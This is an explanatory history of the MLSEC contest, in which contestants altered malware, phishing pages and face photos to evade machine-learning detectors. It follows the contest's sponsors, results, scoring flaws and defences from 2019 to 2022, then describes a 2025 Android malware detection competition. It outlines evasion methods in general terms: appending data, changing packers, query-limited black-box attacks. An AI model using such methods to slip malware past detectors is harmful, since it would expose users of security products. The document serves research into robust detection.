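Some evidence suggests that the weaknesses extended beyond research models. When the Paraná team submitted its files to VirusTotal, fewer antivirus engines detected them than had detected the originals, and for one sample the number fell by almost half. Balazs found that some of the changes could fool certain commercial machine-learning engines. As in Endgame's 2018 tests, the engines on VirusTotal were not complete products, so these results show that the problem existed in industry but not how many customers it exposed. In 2025, the BSides Las Vegas talk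 *Creating the Torment Nexus* reported that minor changes to well-known malware could still sharply reduce detection by both AI-based and traditional scanners.

The contest files supported Balazs's advice to combine machine learning with other methods. Signatures still caught most of the samples to which contestants had only added data, because the original malicious code remained intact. Even a slight change to a packing program, however, can stop an antivirus engine from unpacking a file and reaching the code that its signatures describe, while machine-learning models often flag a packed file as suspicious without unpacking it. A change that defeats one method may therefore be caught by the other, although adding whole sections to a file sometimes reduced detection by both kinds of engine. Balazs suspected that some antivirus engines save time by checking simple properties, such as the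 number of sections, before deciding whether to run a signature test.

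## From 2020: the contest moves to Microsoft and CUJO AI

### The handover

Endgame launched the contest after agreeing in June 2019 to be bought for $234 million by Elastic, the company behind the search software Elasticsearch. Elastic wanted to combine Endgame's endpoint protection with its own tools for collecting and investigating security data. The sale went through on 8 October, about two weeks before the contest closed. Elastic paid mostly in shares and options, with about $27 million in cash (Elastic, 2019). Elastic did not mention the contest in either of its announcements.

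Anderson worked briefly at Elastic and joined Microsoft as a principal architect in 2020, according to The Org, a website that compiles career histories. Balazs left MRG Effitas for CUJO AI, which sells home network security software to internet providers. HITB's conference biography, *Zoltan Balazs*, lists him as head of vulnerability research there.

In January 2020, according to Balazs's account in CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), he e-mailed Anderson to ask about running the contest again, and Anderson agreed. Balazs remembers the month as one of "new companies, and new plans", which suggests that both men had changed jobs or were about to. By March their employers were supporting the project. The founders also obtained the rights to the original code and idea, which was easier than Balazs had expected. He does not say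 who granted the rights, but the most likely parties are MRG Effitas, where he had built the website, and Elastic, as Endgame's new owner.

The contest therefore moved with the two people who had devised it. In 2020 Microsoft became the sponsor, and Balazs's laboratory at CUJO AI built and hosted the platform. Elastic was not a partner that year, but MRG Effitas remained one even though Balazs had left the company. VMRay again provided the sandbox.

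Anderson explained in Microsoft's announcement that the sponsorship was one of several investments in what the company called trustworthy machine learning. He cited a company white paper, which had found that attackers were already targeting businesses that relied heavily on machine learning and that most organisations were poorly placed to respond. When Microsoft launched the 2021 edition, it also cited its own survey, in which 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. Anderson also repeated the founders' hope of attracting people who had attacked image classifiers. Microsoft also had a commercial interest, since it sells antivirus software and paid the prizes in credit for its own cloud service.

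### A harder and more realistic contest

Replacing "Static" with "Security" in the name left room for the phishing and face-recognition tracks that the organisers added later.

The largest change in 2020 was a track for defenders, which ran from 15 June to 23 July. Contestants built malware detectors, and the detectors that qualified became targets for the attackers in August. To qualify, a detector had to catch at least 90% of malware, raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless files, and return each verdict within five seconds. The limit on false alarms would have excluded both neural networks from 2019.

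Attackers now sent files to hosted models and got back only a verdict, as in Anderson's research at Endgame. This put them closer to the position of real criminals than before, when they had every model on their own computers. But the organisers gave everyone a copy of one of the three targets, a model trained on EMBER, so the contest was not entirely black-box.

They also began awarding ties to whoever had sent the fewest queries to the models, instead of whoever finished first. This was a sensible measure of skill, since an attacker who tests thousands of files on a vendor's system risks revealing the attack. Balazs noticed that contestants became cautious and submitted their files much more slowly.

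The winner of each track would receive $2,500 in cloud credit and the runner-up $500. As before, they had to publish their methods.

### The 2020 results

About 60 people registered, slightly fewer than in 2019, and only two defences qualified. Balazs had hoped for more but thought the organisers were lucky to get two, since they were asking people to give them a complete detector of the kind companies sell. Five contestants evaded at least one model with files that still worked, down from 11 the year before, which is unsurprising because the contest was harder.

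A team from the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, led by Konrad Rieck, won the defender track. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's detector, which combined several kinds of protection. Part of it dealt with the semantic gap, the difference between what a static detector reads in a file and what the program does when it runs. Several types of classifier then examined the file, so that a change that fooled one might not fool the others. The detector also kept a record of earlier submissions, which helps against an attacker who sends one altered copy after another, because the copies tend to resemble each other.

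Five attackers tested the three models. The Braunschweig detector had an average evasion rate of 23%, far below the 58% and 94% of the other two, but the best attackers got all their files past all three models. Quiring and colleagues also acknowledged that static analysis has limits that no such design removes.

Those attackers were Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of the Paraná team, who had probably come second in 2019. They reached the maximum score on 6 September. Ryan Reeves overtook them in the last hours of the contest by using fewer queries, and the organisers declared him the winner.

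Reeves then sent in his solution, as the rules required. While reviewing it, Balazs realised that the platform had accepted every file as valid, including files that crashed, during the last five days of the contest. He had introduced the fault while fixing a smaller one. The corrected results put Ceschin and Botacin first and a contestant known as Wunderwuzzi second. According to Balazs, everyone accepted the change.

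The check on whether altered malware still worked had failed for a second year, and this failure mattered more because it had produced the wrong winner. The requirement to publish helped expose the mistake by giving Balazs a reason to examine the winning entry closely.

Ceschin and Botacin had another advantage because they had come second in the defender track, so one of the three models they attacked was their own. Every contestant had the EMBER model, so only the Braunschweig detector was a true black box to the pair. They could presumably test files against the other two in private, without adding to their query count. Balazs advised future contestants that entering a defence would improve their chances as attackers.

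He also checked whether the winning changes affected commercial products. For the first ten samples in the contest, an average of 79% of the engines on VirusTotal detected the originals and 62% detected the winners' versions. Some engines flagged an altered file after missing the original. Adding meaningless data lowered the average to 65%, and a simple method that required no knowledge of machine learning lowered it to 53%. These figures are rough because there were only ten samples and the engines were not complete products, but they suggest that an attacker could reduce detection as much without the skill needed to win the contest.

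### 2021: phishing pages and better defences

More than 120 people registered for the third edition, about twice as many as in 2020. NVIDIA joined as a partner. Microsoft offered a bonus prize for attacks that used Counterfit, its free tool for testing machine-learning systems, so the contest now also promoted a sponsor's product.

The organisers added a track on phishing, in which criminals use fake web pages to steal passwords and other information. Contestants had to alter the code of phishing pages so that CUJO AI's detectors classified them as harmless, without changing how the pages looked on screen. Balazs wanted to make the contest easier to enter for people with little experience of malware. The format also avoided much of the difficulty of checking that altered samples still worked, because comparing two pictures of a web page is far easier than establishing that two programs do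 the same harm.

CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that four contestants got a perfect score on phishing. Most needed only five to eight queries for each successful evasion. Vladislav Tushkanov and Dmitry Evdokimov of the antivirus company Kaspersky won, and Reeves came second. Anderson later studied the entries with Apruzzese and other researchers, and they released the data behind their analysis in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

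The malware track was much harder. Six defences qualified, and for the first time nobody got a perfect score. The leading contestants got between 25 and 32 of the 50 samples past all six models. Ceschin and Botacin won both the attack and the defence, and Alejandro Mosquera came second in both. CUJO AI attributed these results partly to the contestants' knowledge of their own models.

According to CUJO AI, fewer than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions evaded the best defences. That rate makes the defences look stronger than they were because it includes every failed attempt, whereas a criminal can discard the failures and use the one file that gets through. For at least half the samples, the leading attackers eventually found a version that no model recognised.

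The defences may also have raised too many false alarms. Kaspersky tried the models on ordinary programs such as Notepad and Paint. The winning defence flagged most of these clean files, and the others often made the same mistake. Yet each had passed the organisers' test with a false positive rate below 1%. Kaspersky suspected that the organisers and contestants had used the same EMBER data, so the models had learned its peculiarities. It recommended a hidden test set with more clean files. Kaspersky did not say how many files it tried, and its criticism may have been influenced by disappointment, since its staff had also entered the malware track and finished sixth. But the Paraná team had found the same fault in two of the 2019 models.

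The contest had some success in bringing the security and machine learning communities together. In a survey after it ended, half of the respondents said they came from information security, 38% from machine learning and 12% from general software engineering.

### 2022: the malware track disappears

By the fourth edition Anderson had moved again, to Robust Intelligence, a company that tested machine-learning systems for weaknesses. He ran the contest with Balazs and Eugene Neelou, co-founder of the AI security firm Adversa AI (CUJO AI, *Call for Contestants to Compete in the Annual Machine Learning Security Evasion*, 2022). They launched it on 12 August at DEF CON, again in the AI Village. AI Village (2022) called it "one of the premier ML security contests". Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022) still lists Microsoft among the collaborators.

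The organisers dropped both malware tracks. Balazs wrote in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) that they "might come back in the future", but gave no reason for removing them. The phishing track remained, with models that could detect the previous year's most successful trick. Biagio Montaruli won that track.

A new track on face recognition used photographs of ten celebrities. Contestants had to alter each one so that Adversa AI's model mistook it for each of the other nine, which made 90 images. The organisers had said in the call for contestants that an altered face would earn points only if it looked identical to the original, but they measured the resemblance without counting it in the score. This left the track without an equivalent of the functionality constraint. Alexander Meinke won with 89.999912 points out of 90, ahead of Zhe Zhao's 89.999494. Jérôme Rony's images stayed closest to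 the originals, with a similarity score of 61 against Meinke's 54, but he finished fourth.

The organisers also dropped the 2020 rule that rewarded contestants for making fewer queries. Contestants sent 891,640 requests to the face-recognition service and 78,214 to the phishing models, and the load made the platform unstable.

The founders had wanted to lead people who attacked image classifiers towards the harder problem of malware, but three years later their contest offered images instead of malware. It was also small compared with other events. At the same conference, AI Village and NVIDIA ran a month-long contest of 22 challenges in machine-learning security that drew more than 3,000 participants, according to NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition*.

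No edition of MLSEC after 2022 has come to light.

### A successor of a different kind

Academic researchers have since organised similar contests with stricter measurements. For example, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues at the University of Cagliari designed the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition as part of ELSA, a European Union project on safe AI. They held it with a conference on trustworthy machine learning in Denmark, which took place on 9–11 April 2025 according to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*.

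All contestants are defenders. They train a detector on the organisers' data, attack it with the organisers' code, and submit the results. The rules, as set out in *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), divide the contest into three tracks.

| Track | Challenge to the detector | What the attacker knows | Basis for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered lists of an app's features | The features and the detector's scores | Malware caught after up to 100 changes |
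| 2 | Altered apps that still work | Neither the model nor its features | Malware caught after up to 100 changes |
| 3 | Newer apps, with no attack | Not applicable | Combined score for detection and false alarms over four periods |

Track 1 tests a worst case that might never occur, because there may be no working app that matches an altered list. Track 2 tests apps that an attacker can build. In both tracks, the organisers consider a detector's resistance to attack only if it wrongly flags at most 1% of 5,000 harmless apps.

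The choice of data also partly addresses Kaspersky's objection. The training set contains 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, while the test apps date from 2020 to 2022, so a detector cannot do well merely by learning patterns specific to one period. Track 3 directly measures how a detector's performance changes as apps and malware evolve.

Five detectors met the limit on false alarms, four of them based on established methods. The winner, DeepTrust, runs an app through a sequence of neural networks with the same structure but different training. Each network either classifies the app or passes it to the next. An attacker who sees only the final score cannot tell which network produced it, and a change that gets the app past one network may cause another to flag it. The Braunschweig team had used a similar variety of models in 2020.

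Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that DeepTrust beat the next-best entry by up to 266% in Track 1 and 217% in Track 2, meaning it detected up to about 3.7 and 3.2 times as much of the altered malware. These gains are relative, so they do not show how much malware still got through.

Automated attacks make such results easy to compare and repeat, and they avoid the disputes over individual files that upset MLSEC's rankings. But contestants know in advance what kind of attack their detectors will face, and DeepTrust's designers trained it on similar changes. MLSEC's attackers were people who could study a defence and invent something its designers had not expected, so a detector that resists the 2025 attacks might still fail against human attackers.
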